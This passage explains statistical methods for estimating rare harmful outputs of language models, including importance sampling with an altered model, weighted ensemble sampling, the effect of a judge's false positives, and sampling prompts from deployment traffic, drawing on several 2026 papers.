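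The altered version must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could. Suppose half the harm comes from answers that the altered version writes no more often than the original. Most sets of 500 answers would then contain none of them, and the estimate would be half the true value. About one set in 40 would contain such an answer, with a weight of 1, and the estimate would be more than 20 times too high. The estimates would still average to the true value, but almost every one would be wrong. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

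Several 2026 papers show how much more efficient importance sampling can be than ordinary sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The iterative unalignment method estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. For the events that were easiest to verify, those rarer than one in 10 million, it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. However, these events were the appearance of particular tokens, and the models were small, with up to 2.6 billion parameters. The errors were also large: on the smaller model, with 128 answers per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

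*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that doesn't alter the model. The method pauses the model partway through many answers, copies the unfinished answers that look likely to become harmful, and drops some of the others. The copies share the weight of the answer they came from, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the method predicts poorly which answers will become harmful. On one story prompt with a toxicity rate of about 1.2 per 100,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, but a version guided only by the toxicity score was less efficient than ordinary sampling.

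This method's main advantage is that its estimates stay more accurate when the definition of harm changes later. On another prompt, the researchers widened the definition of toxicity and reused the old samples. Two methods that had concentrated on the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low, while this method's estimates were off by 1% to 14%. A developer that often revises its policies might therefore prefer it.

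The judge's false positives also limit all of these methods. With the example judge, the estimate would settle near 50 per 100,000 even if the true rate were one in 10 million. Extremely small estimates are therefore credible only if a program can check for the event exactly, or if the judge's false positives are even rarer than the event.

### Which prompts the estimates describe

These estimates give the chance of harm on a fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks* used 313 harmful requests from a benchmark, so an average of its estimates would describe that benchmark rather than traffic. It leaves estimating rates for ordinary users' prompts to future work.

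Other researchers vary the prompts, but draw them from distributions they constructed. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) sampled variants of school mathematics problems, concentrating on those that models tended to get wrong. This took up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling because the errors clustered. In one template, 82% of a model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. The resulting error rates are for a uniform mix of variants, which no real group of users would send. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated prompts from random numbers to measure how often models write excessively long or repetitive answers. They state that their probabilities do not estimate how often this happens in deployment.

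Searching over prompts can also miss rare events entirely. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling over inputs often gave an estimate of zero for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Among the alternatives they tested on small models, the best choice depended on whether underestimates were considered worse than overestimates. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably choose a method that tends to overestimate.

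To estimate prevalence in deployment, a developer has to average $\mu(t)$ over a random sample of prompts from traffic, like the conversations that Williams and colleagues replayed. But importance sampling removes only the randomness in the answers, not in the choice of prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is dangerous, and the model answers dangerous prompts harmfully 1% of the time, for a prevalence of one in 10 million. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would have a 99% chance of containing no dangerous ones, in which case the developer would miss the harm however accurately they estimated each $\mu(t)$.

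The developer would need about 400,000 random prompts to get a standard error of half the true rate. At 500 answers each, that is 200 million answers, five times as many as ordinary sampling would need. Combining the two kinds of unequal sampling can greatly reduce this number. If a risk score flagged one prompt in 1,000, including all the dangerous ones, about 400 of the flagged prompts would be enough, or 200,000 answers in total. The developer would divide each answer's weight by its prompt's chance of selection. It would still have to give every unflagged prompt some chance of selection, because it can't know in advance that the score has flagged all the dangerous ones.
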